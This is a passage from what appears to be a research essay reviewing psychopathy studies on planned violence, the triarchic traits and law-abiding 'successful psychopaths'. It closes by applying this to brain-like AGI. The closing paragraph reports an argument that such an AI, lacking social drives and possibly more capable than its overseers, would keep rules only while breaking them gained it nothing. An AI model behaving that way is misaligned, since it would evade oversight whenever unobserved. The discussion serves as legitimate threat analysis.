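Critics such as Bushman and Anderson have argued since 2001 that the distinction itself is misleading, because many acts have elements of both. A rater would have to put the dealer with the knife in one category or the other, and that rating would leave out much of what the rater knew about him.

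Camp and colleagues dealt with this by using the whole scale from 1 to 4 and averaging each man's scores over his incidents. Under Cornell's rule, a man with scores of 1, 1 and 4 counts as an instrumental offender, just like a man with three 4s. On the continuous scale, the first averages 2 and the second 4. But a man who lost his temper twice and carried out one deliberate robbery (1, 1 and 4) still gets the same average as a man with three mixed incidents, each scoring 2. A threat of punishment could affect these two men quite differently, so an assessor would need the separate scores.

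A rater who knows a man is psychopathic may also be quicker to see his violence as calculated, and continuous coding does not fix this. Using separate raters for psychopathy and violence helps, but may not be enough if both read about the same crime. The PCL-R manual's descriptions of the interpersonal and emotional items mention "cold-blooded murder" and schemes for personal gain. A planned killing can therefore raise a man's psychopathy score and later be used as evidence that psychopathic men plan their killings.

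Porter and Woodworth reported in 2007 that psychopathic killers tended to exaggerate how reactive their homicides had been, presumably to seem less to blame. A study that relied only on interviews with these men could therefore miss some of their planning.

Camp and colleagues had one team rate psychopathy and a different team assess violence about three months later, using both interviews and files. They expected the usual link between the interpersonal and emotional traits (Factor 1) and instrumental violence. But with both factors in the model, Factor 2 predicted instrumental violence (a standardised weight of 0.24) and Factor 1 had almost no effect (0.03). Factor 2, not Factor 1, was also associated with violence for material gain. The difference between the factors was not significant when tested directly, so the study can't establish that Factor 2 matters more, but it gives no support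 to the idea that coldness drives violence for gain.

One explanation is that violence for gain is often part of a chaotic criminal life. In the same study, incidents involving drug dealing tended to be rated as more instrumental. A drug dealer has debts to collect and stock to protect, and can't ask the police for help with either. He may have many reasons for instrumental violence without being especially good at planning.

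Men with higher Factor 1 scores were less likely to have fought out of fear. This fits earlier research that found weak bodily responses to threat, but a man can be less afraid of his opponent without being more interested in robbing him. The raters also looked for the kind of violence that Cleckley thought typical of psychopaths, committed on a whim and for no reason that anyone else could understand, but they hardly ever found it.

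### Newer studies of separate traits

If the traits behind planned and angry violence were clearly different, an assessor could use a person's profile to guess how he would respond to a threat. Research since 2015 gives only limited help with this.

Thomson, Kjaervik and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Psychopathy in Subtypes of Aggression and Gun Violence*, surveyed 458 adults whom a hospital in Virginia had treated for violent injuries, more than half of them gunshot wounds. Such patients have a high risk of further violence but, unlike prisoners, live in the community. The table shows how each part of a psychopathy questionnaire correlated with the two types of aggression.

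| Traits | Proactive aggression | Reactive aggression |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal (manipulation, deceit) | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Emotional (callousness, lack of remorse) | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Lifestyle (impulsiveness, thrill-seeking) | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Antisocial (past crime, threats, attacks) | 0.59 | 0.49 |

All four sets of traits were associated with both types of aggression. When the researchers held the other traits and the other type of aggression constant, interpersonal and antisocial traits predicted proactive aggression, while emotional and lifestyle traits predicted reactive aggression. The result for emotional traits is surprising on the cold-predator view, because it means callous people were more prone to angry violence than their other traits would suggest. Thomson and colleagues suspect that such people have trouble controlling their emotions or misread other people's faces, but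 they didn't test either idea.

The results for guns were similar. About 20% of participants admitted reactive gun violence, such as shooting at someone who had teased them, and 11% admitted proactive gun violence, such as using a gun to rob someone. Emotional traits predicted reactive gun violence, and antisocial traits predicted proactive gun violence. But the antisocial part of the questionnaire asks about threats, attacks and carrying weapons, so it partly measures the behaviour it is supposed to predict.

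These differences between traits are also fragile. The four sets of scores correlate with one another at 0.64 to 0.72, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one. Interpersonal traits correlated positively with reactive aggression, but the association became negative once the model included the other traits, and the researchers regard this reversal as a statistical artefact. They also cite a homicide study by Sohn and colleagues that found nearly the opposite pattern, with emotional traits more closely tied to proactive killings and antisocial traits to reactive ones.

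Other studies are no more consistent. In *Morphology of the criminal brain* (2020), Factor 1 correlated at 0.41 with offenders' proactive aggression and 0.33 with their reactive aggression, while Factor 2 correlated at 0.30 and 0.35. This is the traditional pattern, but the sample was so small that correlations below about 0.4 weren't statistically significant. Among the meta-analyses that Gillespie and colleagues list, Cardinale and Marsh (2020) found that psychopathy questionnaires correlated more strongly with proactive aggression (0.41) than with reactive aggression (0.30). Sleep and colleagues (2019) found that meanness correlated at 0.39 with both, and that disinhibition, or weak impulse control, correlated at 0.47 with proactive aggression and 0.43 with reactive. Disinhibition should have correlated only weakly with proactive aggression if that kind of aggression came mostly from people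 with good self-control.

### What an assessor can infer from a planned offence

A planned offence shows that the offender can think ahead, at least sometimes. If he wore a mask, chose a time without witnesses or got rid of the weapon, he was evidently also thinking about getting caught. The threat of punishment is more likely to deter him than someone whose violence always follows an insult.

However, the threat he perceived at the time was not enough to stop him. He may have cared little about prison, wanted the money badly, or misjudged the risk. Suppose a robber expects to gain 1,000, would lose 20,000 if caught, and thinks the chance of being caught is 2%. His expected loss is 400, so he goes ahead. Doubling the penalty would raise it only to 800, which would still not deter him. If the true chance is 30%, his expected loss is 6,000, and convincing him of this would deter him without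 any change in the law. According to a 2018 handbook chapter by Porter, Woodworth and Black, psychopathic offenders tend to believe that planned violence is less likely to lead to arrest. A man who believes this might plan carefully and still misjudge whether a crime is worth the risk.

The assessor should ask what the offender thought his chances were and whether he has ever dropped a plan because the risk seemed too high. An abandoned robbery is much better evidence than a completed one that sanctions affect him, but it rarely appears in a file.

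Someone who responds to sanctions when he plans may not respond to them when he is angry. In the hospital study, planned and angry aggression correlated at 0.63. People who had used a gun for gain had roughly 70 times the odds of having used one in anger, after the researchers accounted for psychopathy and access to guns. The estimate is very imprecise, but even its lower limit is above 20. An assessor who finds a planned offence in someone's record should expect angry ones as well, and a higher chance of arrest may do little to prevent the angry ones.

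## Separating boldness, meanness and disinhibition

One person breaks a rule because hurting others doesn't bother them, and another because they act before thinking. A total psychopathy score adds callousness and impulsiveness together, so an assessor can't use it to tell these two people apart.

Boldness makes the total even harder to interpret. *Operationalizing the Triarchic Conceptualization of Psychopathy* (Patrick, 2010) reports that 260 male students averaged 67 points on the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure, 36 of them from boldness. A man with 80 points could be confident but otherwise ordinary (50 for boldness, 15 for meanness and 15 for disinhibition), callous (30, 35 and 15) or reckless (30, 15 and 35).

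### The three traits

*Triarchic conceptualization of psychopathy* (Patrick, Fowles and Krueger, 2009) proposed the three-trait model to reconcile older descriptions of psychopathy. Cleckley's patients seemed confident and well adjusted, and he thought they did harm because they were shallow and feckless. Other writers of his time, who studied criminals, emphasised coldness and viciousness. Both descriptions included poor impulse control. In the model's terms, Cleckley's psychopath is bold and disinhibited, while the criminal psychopath is mean and disinhibited. Neither description fits a mean person with good self-control, who is the most likely candidate for prudential rule-following.

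The questionnaire has 58 statements, which cover things like these:

- Boldness (19 statements): coping well with stress, talking people into things, rarely feeling embarrassed, not avoiding physical danger
- Meanness (19 statements): having little sympathy, not minding other people's pain, taunting people to stir up trouble, enjoying a fight
- Disinhibition (20 statements): acting on immediate needs, missing appointments, getting into trouble for ignoring consequences, having stolen from a shop or a car

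About half of the meanness statements describe indifference to other people's feelings. Most of the others are about fighting, taunting, hurting people or looking for thrills. Someone who didn't care about others but got no pleasure from hurting them would therefore get only a middling score. A very high scorer probably enjoys some kinds of rule-breaking for their own sake, and so has more impulses to restrain out of prudence.

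Five of the disinhibition statements are admissions of theft, fraud or robbery. A man who spent weeks planning a robbery would have to agree that he has robbed someone, and his answer would be scored as a sign of poor self-control.

Patrick suggests that the traits have partly different causes. He links disinhibition to weak functioning in the frontal brain regions that restrain behaviour, so that past experience and likely consequences have little influence on what the person does. Boldness and meanness may both start from low fear, which develops into meanness in people who lack close attachments.

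The traits overlap in practice. Patrick reports that meanness correlates at about 0.4 with disinhibition and 0.2 with boldness, while boldness and disinhibition are almost unrelated. *Examining the Factor Structure and Validity of the Triarchic Model of Psychopathy* (Collison, Lynam and Miller, 2019) tested whether answers to triarchic questionnaires fall into three groups and found a poor fit. The three scores therefore don't measure cleanly separate traits, but they are still more informative than one total.

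### Comparing students with prisoners

Patrick's manual also gives average scores for students and prisoners. The boldness figures come from different samples than the other two.

| Trait | Male students | Male prisoners | Female students | Female prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boldness | 36 | 35 | 32 | not given |
| Meanness | 15 | 22 | 9 | 11 |
| Disinhibition | 13 | 39 | 11 | 33 |

The gap between male students and male prisoners is about 0.7 standard deviations for meanness and 2.6 for disinhibition. The female prisoners were hardly meaner than the female students but far more disinhibited. Evidently, many people end up in prison without being especially callous.

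Some of the gap in disinhibition is circular, because five of the statements are about theft, fraud and robbery, and people in prison are more likely to have stolen something. Each statement is worth at most 3 points, so these five could account for no more than 15 points of the 26-point gap between the male groups. At least 11 points must come from the other statements, such as those about missed appointments and acting without thinking.

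### What each trait predicts

The main meta-analysis of the model is *An examination of the Triarchic Model of psychopathy's nomological network* (Sleep, Weiss and colleagues, 2019). Meanness and disinhibition predicted much the same things, including externalising behaviour, which covers aggression, crime and substance abuse. Boldness had only a small link with externalising behaviour and was more closely related to good adjustment.

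Some of that similarity arises because people who score high on one trait tend to score high on the other. Researchers can reduce this problem by entering all three traits in one statistical model, which estimates how much each adds among people who have equal scores on the other two.

Veltman, Poulton and colleagues (2023), in *Construct Validity of Triarchic Model Traits*, did this with 1,037 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. They scored the traits from a personality questionnaire taken at 18, using no statements about antisocial behaviour, and related the scores to outcomes at 26. Each number in the table is the predicted change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when one trait is one standard deviation higher and the other two stay the same.

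| Outcome at 26 | Boldness | Meanness | Disinhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal convictions | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Variety of crimes admitted | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Antisocial personality symptoms | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Alcohol dependence symptoms | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Marijuana dependence symptoms | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Anxiety symptoms | −0.08 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Depression symptoms | −0.08 | −0.05 | 0.17 |

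Meanness was the strongest predictor of crime and substance dependence, and disinhibition improved the prediction. Disinhibition was the main predictor only for anxiety and depression. These results are surprising because in prison research, the impulsive and antisocial Factor 2 of the PCL-R predicted misconduct better than the interpersonal and emotional Factor 1. One likely reason is that Factor 2 gives points for past offences, so impulsiveness loses that advantage when a questionnaire leaves them out.

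Even together, the traits explained only 7% of the variation in convictions and 21% in the variety of crimes. The conviction count started at age 14, so some convictions came before the questionnaire.

Other studies link the traits to outcomes differently. Veltman and colleagues describe work by Garofalo's team on a large group of high-risk young people, in which meanness was most closely related to violence and disinhibition to substance use. In *Associations between triarchic traits and mental health symptoms*, disinhibition predicted substance problems, antisocial behaviour and distress, while meanness predicted none of them. There is good evidence that both traits matter, but which is the stronger predictor depends on the sample, the outcome and probably the questionnaire. When researchers dropped the questionnaire statements that overlap most with aggression and antisocial behaviour,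 the correlations with such behaviour fell by about 0.1 but didn't disappear.

The same overlap affects research on misconduct at work. One disinhibition statement is about missing work without calling in, and another is about causing problems at work by being irresponsible, so disinhibition scores are guaranteed to correlate somewhat with workplace misconduct.

In *The Relation Between Psychopathy and Sexual Aggression*, West, Du and colleagues (2025) pooled 117 samples with 41,009 people and found a correlation of 0.30 between overall psychopathy and sexual aggression. Hardly any of the studies had measured boldness, meanness and disinhibition directly, so the researchers estimated how much of each psychopathy questionnaire reflects each trait and checked whether those proportions affected the results. The predicted correlation rises from 0.19 to 0.31 when meanness makes up half of a questionnaire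 instead of a quarter. The same change raises the correlation from 0.24 to 0.32 for disinhibition and lowers it from 0.28 to 0.20 for boldness.

This method compares questionnaires rather than people. The effect of meanness was also no longer significant when the researchers left out studies of child molestation. They summarise the result as a negative relation between boldness and sexual aggression, but this seems too strong, because even for a hypothetical questionnaire that measured only boldness, their model predicts a correlation with sexual aggression of 0.05, which is close to zero but not negative.

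### The dispute over boldness

Boldness may not belong in a measure of psychopathy if it has so little to do with misconduct. In their 2012 meta-analysis, *An Examination of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory's Nomological Network*, Miller and Lynam argued against including it, based on evidence about fearless dominance, which is nearly the same trait. Weiss, Crowe and colleagues (2021), in *Examining hypothesized interactive and curvilinear relations between psychopathic traits and externalizing problems*, explain that the critics think a trait belongs to a personality disorder only if it causes some harm. Boldness is at most weakly related to crime and aggression, and it is associated with emotional stability, sociability and even heroic altruism.

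Lilienfeld, Patrick and others reply that misconduct is only one test of whether boldness belongs in psychopathy. Boldness is prominent in Cleckley's description, and some who defend including it regard crime as a consequence of psychopathy, not part of it. *The Role of Boldness in Psychopathy* (Berg, Lilienfeld and Sellbom, 2017) describes a position in which boldness is necessary but not sufficient for psychopathy, so a bold person who is neither mean nor disinhibited wouldn't count as psychopathic.

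The defenders also think boldness may act as a mask, because a calm, likeable person with no conscience may find it easier to win trust, avoid detection and persuade a parole officer that they are safe. On this view, boldness could do harm without raising the number of recorded offences. The Dunedin figures fit this loosely, since bolder people admitted to more kinds of crime but had no more convictions than others, though they may just have been more willing to admit their crimes.

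Clinicians' ratings give the defenders some support. When all three traits were used to predict total PCL-R scores among 157 male prisoners in Patrick's manual, boldness had a larger weight (0.29) than meanness (0.12) or disinhibition (0.10). Most of boldness's contribution came from the items on charm, grandiosity and manipulation. Boldness also helped predict scores on the antisocial behaviour items in these prisoners (0.20), but not among 169 men in a treatment programme for offenders with drug and alcohol problems (0.02). In *Associations between triarchic traits and mental health symptoms*, boldness and disinhibition both predicted more antisocial behaviour and substance problems, but boldness predicted less distress.

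Much of this dispute is about what the word "psychopathy" should mean, but several teams have tried to answer the factual question of whether boldness makes callous or impulsive people more dangerous.

### Testing whether the traits work in combination

Boldness might be harmless in most people but harmful in impulsive ones, who would be reckless without the fear that holds others back. Researchers test this by adding a product of the two traits to the model:

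misconduct = a + b × boldness + c × impulsiveness + d × (boldness × impulsiveness)

If d is zero, being bolder has the same effect on everyone. If d is positive, it has a worse effect on impulsive people. A related idea is that moderate boldness protects people and only extreme boldness causes trouble. The relation between boldness and misconduct would then be a curve.

Weiss and colleagues tested both ideas with about 1,700 American offenders, roughly half from prisons and half from court-ordered drug and alcohol treatment. They looked at aggression, substance problems and antisocial behaviour, plus arrests after release for 1,087 of the offenders. Boldness had no significant extra effect in impulsive people, and extreme boldness was no worse than less extreme boldness. The team included Lilienfeld as well as Miller and Lynam, so neither side can easily dismiss the result as the other's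 work.

*Fearless dominance/boldness is not strongly related to externalizing behaviors* (Crowe, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) found no curved relationship either, among 787 students and 596 online workers. Boldness interacted significantly only with meanness, and only for substance use. *Synergistic Effects between Triarchic Psychopathy Constructs and Diverse Forms of Antisocial Behavior* (Duvall, 2024) also found an interaction between boldness and meanness, among 147 students, for hostile acts towards other people but not for crime. These two results don't confirm each other, because they concern different behaviour. Either could be due to chance, since about one in twenty tests is significant at the 5% level even when there is no real effect.

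Weiss and colleagues list three earlier studies in which boldness did matter more at high levels of impulsiveness. The outcomes were treatment failure, predatory aggression and sexually predatory attitudes. Boldness combined with impulsiveness may matter for manipulative or predatory behaviour and not for crime in general. The evidence so far is against a broad effect.

For prudential rule-following, the combination of meanness and disinhibition is more important. If careful people keep rules out of self-interest, meanness should lead to fewer offences in people with good self-control than in impulsive people, at least when someone is watching. Weiss and colleagues' main test couldn't show this, because its impulsiveness score also included ruthless self-interest, which is close to meanness.

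Such people are also hard to find. If meanness and disinhibition follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5, roughly as they did in the Dunedin study, only about 4 people in 1,000 are at least one standard deviation above average on meanness and at least one below average on disinhibition. The Dunedin study would have included about four.

### Two invented profiles

Vera is high in meanness and low in disinhibition, and Tom is the reverse. They are equally bold and have the same total score. Suppose each gets 100 chances a year to gain something by breaking a rule.

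Vera acts without thinking on 2 of these occasions. On the other 98, she breaks the rule if the risk is low enough to be worth taking. Tom acts without thinking on 10 occasions, and on the other 90 he would feel too bad about breaking the rule to do it. In this example, the risk is worth taking on none of Vera's 98 occasions under close monitoring, half of them under weak monitoring, and all of them when nobody is watching.

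| Monitoring | Vera breaks | Tom breaks | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 2 rules | 10 rules | Partly tested: Factor 2 predicted prison misconduct somewhat better than Factor 1 |
| Weak | 51 rules | 10 rules | Hardly tested: in one coin game, a threat of checks seemed to deter Machiavellian people most |
| None | 100 rules | 10 rules | Partly tested: in safe cheating tasks, dark traits predicted cheating and impulsiveness did not |

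The numbers are made up, but the pattern follows from the prudential explanation. Vera should behave better than Tom under close monitoring and much worse without it, while Tom's conduct should hardly change. None of the studies in the table followed the same people through all three conditions with separate scores for meanness and disinhibition.

The prediction for close monitoring is the most doubtful. Factor 1 also predicted prison misconduct, so cold prisoners as a group don't behave as well as Vera, though many of them are probably impulsive too. The predicted direction has reasonable support for situations where nobody is watching, but 100 is too high because few people in cheating experiments take everything they can. The 15-round shop game gives some support for Tom's lapses, since disinhibited players were less likely to follow one cooperative choice with another.

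Most of everyday life is weakly monitored, so the Dunedin results offer a rough check on the middle row. If Vera is one standard deviation above average on meanness and one below on disinhibition, her predicted score for variety of crimes is 0.31 − 0.16 = 0.15 standard deviations above average, and Tom's is 0.15 below. For convictions, the figures are 0.07 above and 0.07 below. These differences are in the same direction as in the table, but much smaller. The model also adds up the effects of each trait separately, so it can't show whether Vera's self-control changes what her meanness leads to.

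At some level of monitoring between close and weak, 8 of the 98 chances Vera considers would be worth the risk, and she and Tom would each break 10 rules a year. Counting breaches wouldn't distinguish them. Looking at the details would help more, because most of Vera's breaches would be profitable and hard to detect, while Tom would break rules even when he was almost certain to be caught.

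## Explaining why many people high in psychopathic traits keep the law

Vera is invented, but people somewhat like her should exist outside prison, and psychologists have been looking for them since the 1970s. They use the term "successful psychopathy" for strong psychopathic traits in someone who stays out of prison or does well in life. It isn't obvious that most of these people keep the law, but a common explanation for those who do is that cooperation benefits them.

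### Recruiting callous people outside prison

*Methodology for Studying Noninstitutionalized Psychopaths* (Widom, 1977) describes recruiting participants through a small advertisement in a Boston counterculture newspaper. *On the trail of the elusive successful psychopath* (Smith, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2014) quotes one version, which asked for "charming, aggressive, carefree people who are impulsively irresponsible but are good at handling people". Twenty-three men and five women answered. About 65% met the criteria for sociopathy, an informal term similar to psychopathy, and several had responsible jobs, such as business manager or investment banker.

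They were not especially law-abiding. They had often been arrested but rarely convicted. *Construct Validity of Psychopathy in a Community Sample* (Salekin, Trobst and Krioukova, 2001) reports that 12 of the 28 (42.8%) had spent time in an institution. This is probably due in large part to the advertisement, which asked for impulsive and irresponsible people. A callous person who carefully avoided trouble would have had little reason to answer it.

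Later advertisements did somewhat better. For *An empirical investigation of psychopathy in a noninstitutionalized and noncriminal sample* (2006), researchers rated 54 volunteers on the PCL-R. The volunteers scored only moderately high, and they had more of the interpersonal and emotional traits than of the impulsive and antisocial ones. About 40% reported no contact with the criminal justice system.

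Surveys of children avoid the bias of studying only people who answer an advertisement. *Examination of the Successful Psychopathy Conceptualization in Youth with Callous-Unemotional Traits* (Myers, 2016) cites a national study of 7,977 children aged 5 to 16, many of whom were callous but had no significant conduct problems. They had had little time to commit crimes, but callousness evidently doesn't always come with serious rule-breaking.

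### Not convicted and not offending

Researchers often count people as successful psychopaths if they have never had a conviction. In *Social status as one key indicator of successful psychopathy*, Persson and Lilienfeld (2019) list this as one of six definitions in use and distinguish it from refraining from serious antisocial behaviour. Much crime goes undetected, and whether a court convicts someone depends partly on the country and the type of offence. Age matters too, since a 60-year-old who has offended for decades without a conviction has avoided the courts for much longer than a 20-year-old has.

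The difference is large in the best recent community sample. For *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting*, Nero, Dressel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 288 American adults whose scores on the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure were in the top 5% for their gender, and 427 people with lower scores. The table shows how many admitted an offence and how many reported a conviction.

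| Offence | High scorers: admitted | High scorers: convicted | Others: admitted | Others: convicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 86% | 32% | 42% | 17% |
| Driving under the influence | 61% | 9% | 19% | 7% |
| Theft | 53% | 6% | 12% | 3% |
| Assault | 42% | 7% | 6% | 2% |

68% of the high scorers had no conviction, but only 14% said they had never committed any of the offences. If everyone with a conviction also admitted an offence, about 80% of the unconvicted high scorers had broken the law, compared with 30% of the unconvicted people in the other group. The offences included drug possession and truancy, so some of these people may have done nothing very serious.

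After allowing for age, gender, income and intelligence, high scorers had 13 times the odds of having committed a crime but only three times the odds of a conviction. They may have been good at avoiding detection. They were also nearly nine years younger on average, so they had had less time to be convicted, and some may have exaggerated their crimes.

Most of the high scorers took the test on a website about psychopathy, and people whose behaviour has caused trouble are probably more likely to look for such a site. The true share of law-abiding people among high scorers could therefore be well above 14%. The 44 who were also interviewed averaged 14.3 out of 24 on a short version of the PCL-R, below the traditional clinical cut-off of 18.

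The offences don't seem very calculated. Reckless driving (59%) and vandalism (56%) were about as common as theft, although they bring in no money.

Workplace studies have a similar difficulty, because having a good job is not evidence of good conduct. Smith and colleagues describe research in which coworkers saw psychopathic employees as good communicators and strategic thinkers, and other research linking psychopathy to bullying, employee theft and poor management. Myers adds embezzlement, tax fraud and spreading lies about coworkers, all of which can happen without an arrest. *Successful Psychopathy*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, reported "minimal" rigorous evidence that psychopathic traits help people succeed.

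### Rival explanations

Some high scorers do seem to keep most laws, and there are several explanations of how they differ from those who don't.

- **A milder form.** Law-abiding people simply have less of every trait. Among people with equal scores, nothing else should matter much.
- **A different mix.** Law-abiding people are bold or callous but not impulsive, so their total score is misleading.
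- **Protection.** Intelligence or a good upbringing keeps some people out of trouble. The traits should then lead to less crime in people who have these advantages.
- **Compensation.** Some people develop enough self-control to restrain their antisocial impulses. Their self-control should grow over the years, and their offending should fall as it does.

None of these four accounts explains a person's motive for keeping the law. Self-control allows a person to act on a fear of prison or on a promise to their mother. Prudence could be part of the explanation under any of the four, but so could another motive.

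The milder form probably accounts for part of the difference, because scores in community samples tend to be moderate when someone other than the participant does the rating. There is also support for a different mix of traits. In Persson and Lilienfeld's survey of 591 people, bolder people had higher social status and more disinhibited people had lower status. But the survey concerned status, which an unscrupulous person can also have. *Elucidating Successful Manifestations of Psychopathy* (Veltman, 2024) defined success more broadly, by crime, wealth, health and relationships, and used two large datasets that tracked people over time. The results supported both a different mix of traits and protection by cognitive and environmental factors.

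### Does intelligence protect?

If callous people obey the law because they can work out the consequences, intelligent ones should obey it more. Myers describes a study of students by Wall, Sellbom and Goodwin that found this pattern for verbal intelligence. Based on similar findings, the psychologists Gao and Raine proposed in 2010 that intelligence and good executive functioning (planning and control of one's actions) help some psychopathic people think through what could happen to them if they committed a crime. On this view, they hold back to avoid harm to themselves rather than to others, which is almost exactly prudential rule-following. Gao and Raine were suggesting an interpretation, though, and the student study did not measure anyone's reasons.

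Myers tested the protective effect in 1,216 boys whom police had arrested for the first time, for offences such as theft, vandalism and minor assault. The boys completed a questionnaire on callousness, an intelligence test and a measure of impulse control. A year later, most of them also did a computer task in which they had to stop themselves pressing a key. Over two years, Myers tracked what they admitted doing and how often police arrested them.

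Boys with better impulse control admitted fewer offences, but the link was no stronger in callous boys than in others. Among callous boys, the more intelligent reported more physical aggression. This may be a chance result, since Myers ran more than 30 such tests and only two, which overlapped, were significant. But there was no sign that brighter callous boys behaved better, or that they did the same things and avoided arrest. Every boy in the study had already been arrested, though, so it left out any who had been careful enough to avoid it.

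Other studies of young people have produced conflicting results. According to *Psychopathy Scores Predict Recidivism in High-risk Youth*, most research links higher intelligence to less reoffending, but some studies have found the highest risk in young people with both high intelligence and strong psychopathic traits.

Even if intelligence does protect adults, prudence and protection would be hard to tell apart. Intelligent people tend to get better jobs and therefore have more to lose. The bookkeeper's theft didn't pay because it put 15,000 in future earnings at risk. For someone in casual work with only 2,000 in earnings to lose, the expected loss would fall from 1,250 to 600, and the same theft would pay.

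### Stress responses in convicted and unconvicted men

*Autonomic stress reactivity and executive functions in successful and unsuccessful criminal psychopaths* (Ishikawa et al., 2001) compared 16 psychopathic people with convictions, 13 without, and 26 controls. The study recorded participants' bodily responses during a task meant to arouse emotion and gave them the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by a hidden rule and have to notice when it changes.

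The convicted group's hearts and circulation reacted less to stress than the controls' did. The unconvicted group reacted more strongly than either of the others and did better at a card-sorting test in which the rules change. This fits prudence quite well, because a heart that races at the thought of trouble gives a person a warning, and quickly noticing that the rules have changed helps them adapt to a new risk.

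But as the title indicates, the unconvicted men were also criminals, and were successful only in that they had avoided conviction. Prudence can lead people to obey the law or to offend carefully, and strong stress responses may have led these men to offend carefully. They had also experienced more parental absence in childhood than the other groups, which is some evidence against the idea that a good upbringing protects.

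Thirteen people is a very small group, and later work gives reasons for doubt. *No Association Between Autonomic Functioning and Psychopathy and Aggression in Multi-Problem Young Adults* (Zijlmans, Marhe and colleagues, 2021) studied 112 young men and found no link. It didn't compare convicted with unconvicted psychopathic men, so it isn't a failed replication. In *Associations between ANS activity and psychopathic traits*, the results depended on the type of stress, the bodily response and the questionnaire. In *Stability Subtypes of Callous–Unemotional Traits and Conduct Disorder Symptoms and Their Correlates*, adolescents who stayed callous over time but had few conduct problems were low in anxiety. If fear restrained them, one would expect high anxiety, though someone can calculate risks without feeling anxious.

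### Self-control that grows over time

*What makes a "successful" psychopath?* (Lasko and Chester, 2021) is the main test of compensation. It used data from a seven-year study of 1,354 American adolescents whom courts had found responsible for serious offences, such as sexual assault or weapons offences. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, the adolescents regularly completed questionnaires on psychopathic traits, impulse control and suppression of aggression, and reported any new offences. Those who didn't reoffend counted as successful.

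Adolescents who started with stronger grandiose and manipulative psychopathic traits improved faster in impulse control and suppression of aggression. The effect was larger among those who reoffended less. PsyPost's *Longitudinal study suggests greater impulse control separates successful from unsuccessful psychopaths* (2021) quotes the researchers as saying that these adolescents may still end up with less self-control than their peers. On a scale of 0 to 10, for example, one of them might rise from 3 to 6 while a less psychopathic adolescent rose from 6 to 7.

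Some of the faster growth could be a statistical effect. A boy who fills in the first questionnaire during a bad month will probably look more psychopathic and less self-controlled than he usually is, and will seem to improve when the month is over. This wouldn't easily explain why the growth was greater among those who stayed out of trouble. But staying out of trouble might have caused their greater growth, rather than the reverse, by giving them a calmer life in which self-control came more easily.

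Other findings fit less well. Myers cites a study by Hampton, Drabick and Steinberg, apparently of the same 1,354 adolescents, in which those with both high intelligence and strong psychopathic traits later reported the most offending. Among 1,170 boys with similarly serious offences, Baskin-Sommers and colleagues found the most violence in those who were both callous and high in executive control. Nero and colleagues found that older high scorers reported more antisocial behaviour than younger ones, whereas in the comparison group older people reported less. They questioned each person only once, so this may be a difference between generations, but it isn't what one would expect if high scorers generally learned restraint.

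If compensation does occur, it removes an obstacle to prudence, but it doesn't show why the young people restrained themselves. A boy may stop fighting because he fears another sentence, because his girlfriend has threatened to leave, or because he is tired of fighting.

### What would show that prudence is the reason

The simplest way to learn why people obey the law is to ask them. Nero and colleagues asked participants which crimes they had committed, but not what had kept them from committing others. The findings of Ishikawa, Myers, and Lasko and Chester also concern abilities and conduct, so any conclusion about motive is an inference. Salekin and colleagues infer that psychopathic people in the community may be better at weighing advantages and disadvantages than those in institutions. Their evidence is that Widom's volunteers could wait for a larger reward and that participants in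 another small study learned from experience in a card game, which suggests that both groups could be prudent.

The student plagiarism research came closer to examining motives. It found that fear of punishment didn't help explain why psychopathic students cheated more, but it didn't show what keeps others honest.

Researchers would need to interpret answers about motives cautiously anyway, because a manipulative person might claim to have principles, and a person who likes to seem ruthless might claim to have none.

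A change in sanctions would be a better test. Driving under the influence would be a good offence to study, because so many of Nero's high scorers admitted to it and police can vary the number of roadside checks. As with closer checks on parolees, more roadside checks should have the largest effect on callous people with good self-control. The closest existing evidence comes from the coin game with a threat of checks, but only a 25-cent bonus was at stake.

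To complete the test, researchers would need to know how callous, law-abiding people behave when nobody is watching. Dark traits do predict cheating in tasks where cheating is safe, as the prudential explanation requires, but researchers had not first established that the people who cheated were callous and law-abiding. The evidence that prudence keeps such people within the law is therefore almost entirely indirect. It consists of separate findings about callousness, self-control and responses to threats, mostly from studies of different people.

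### Reasons other than prudence

A purely prudential account also assumes that callous people have nothing else to restrain them, which is probably too simple. Nero and colleagues asked participants to think of seven real people, from the one closest to them to a near stranger, and to choose between keeping an imaginary sum and sharing with each. The amount a person would give up falls with social distance roughly as

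v = V₀/(1 + kN)

where V₀ is the starting value, N is the social distance from 1 to 100, and k is how steeply generosity falls. Suppose V₀ is $80. Someone with a k of 0.05 would give up about $76 for the closest person and $23 for someone at distance 50. With a k of 0.2, the amounts would be $67 and $7.

High scorers had a steeper fall, and of the three triarchic traits, only meanness predicted it. A steep fall does not mean indifference to everyone, since high scorers could still be attached to a few people or be generous to them out of self-interest. This low regard for others accounted for only about 4% of the difference in antisocial behaviour between the groups, so most of the difference must come from something else.

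There are other hints in the game experiments, where callous students made larger offers to friends and some high scorers reported feeling guilty after exploiting a partner. The psychopathic prisoners who gave up money to reject unfair offers also seem to have had some idea of fairness, at least when they were the victims. None of this shows that these people thought it wrong to break the law or took pride in keeping it.

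In practice, attachments are hard to separate from prudence. Myers cites the theory that ties to school and other institutions make young people less likely to rebel, whatever their personality. A callous man might stay honest because prison would separate him from his daughter. If he would miss her, fear of punishment keeps him honest, but only because he cares about her.

Some callous people may also have little to gain from crime. A well-paid surgeon who feels nothing for her patients doesn't need to rob anyone, and may never have considered it. She still wouldn't rob people if the police disappeared, but she might start if she lost her income.

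## Applying the argument to a brain-like AGI without social drives

The surgeon who might start robbing people if she lost her income may still be attached to a few people, and she can't overpower the police. A brain-like AGI might have no attachments at all, and might one day be more capable than everyone who oversees it. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues that such an AGI would keep rules only as long as it gained nothing by breaking them. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he expects the same of artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people. He uses "sociopath" and "psychopath" interchangeably.

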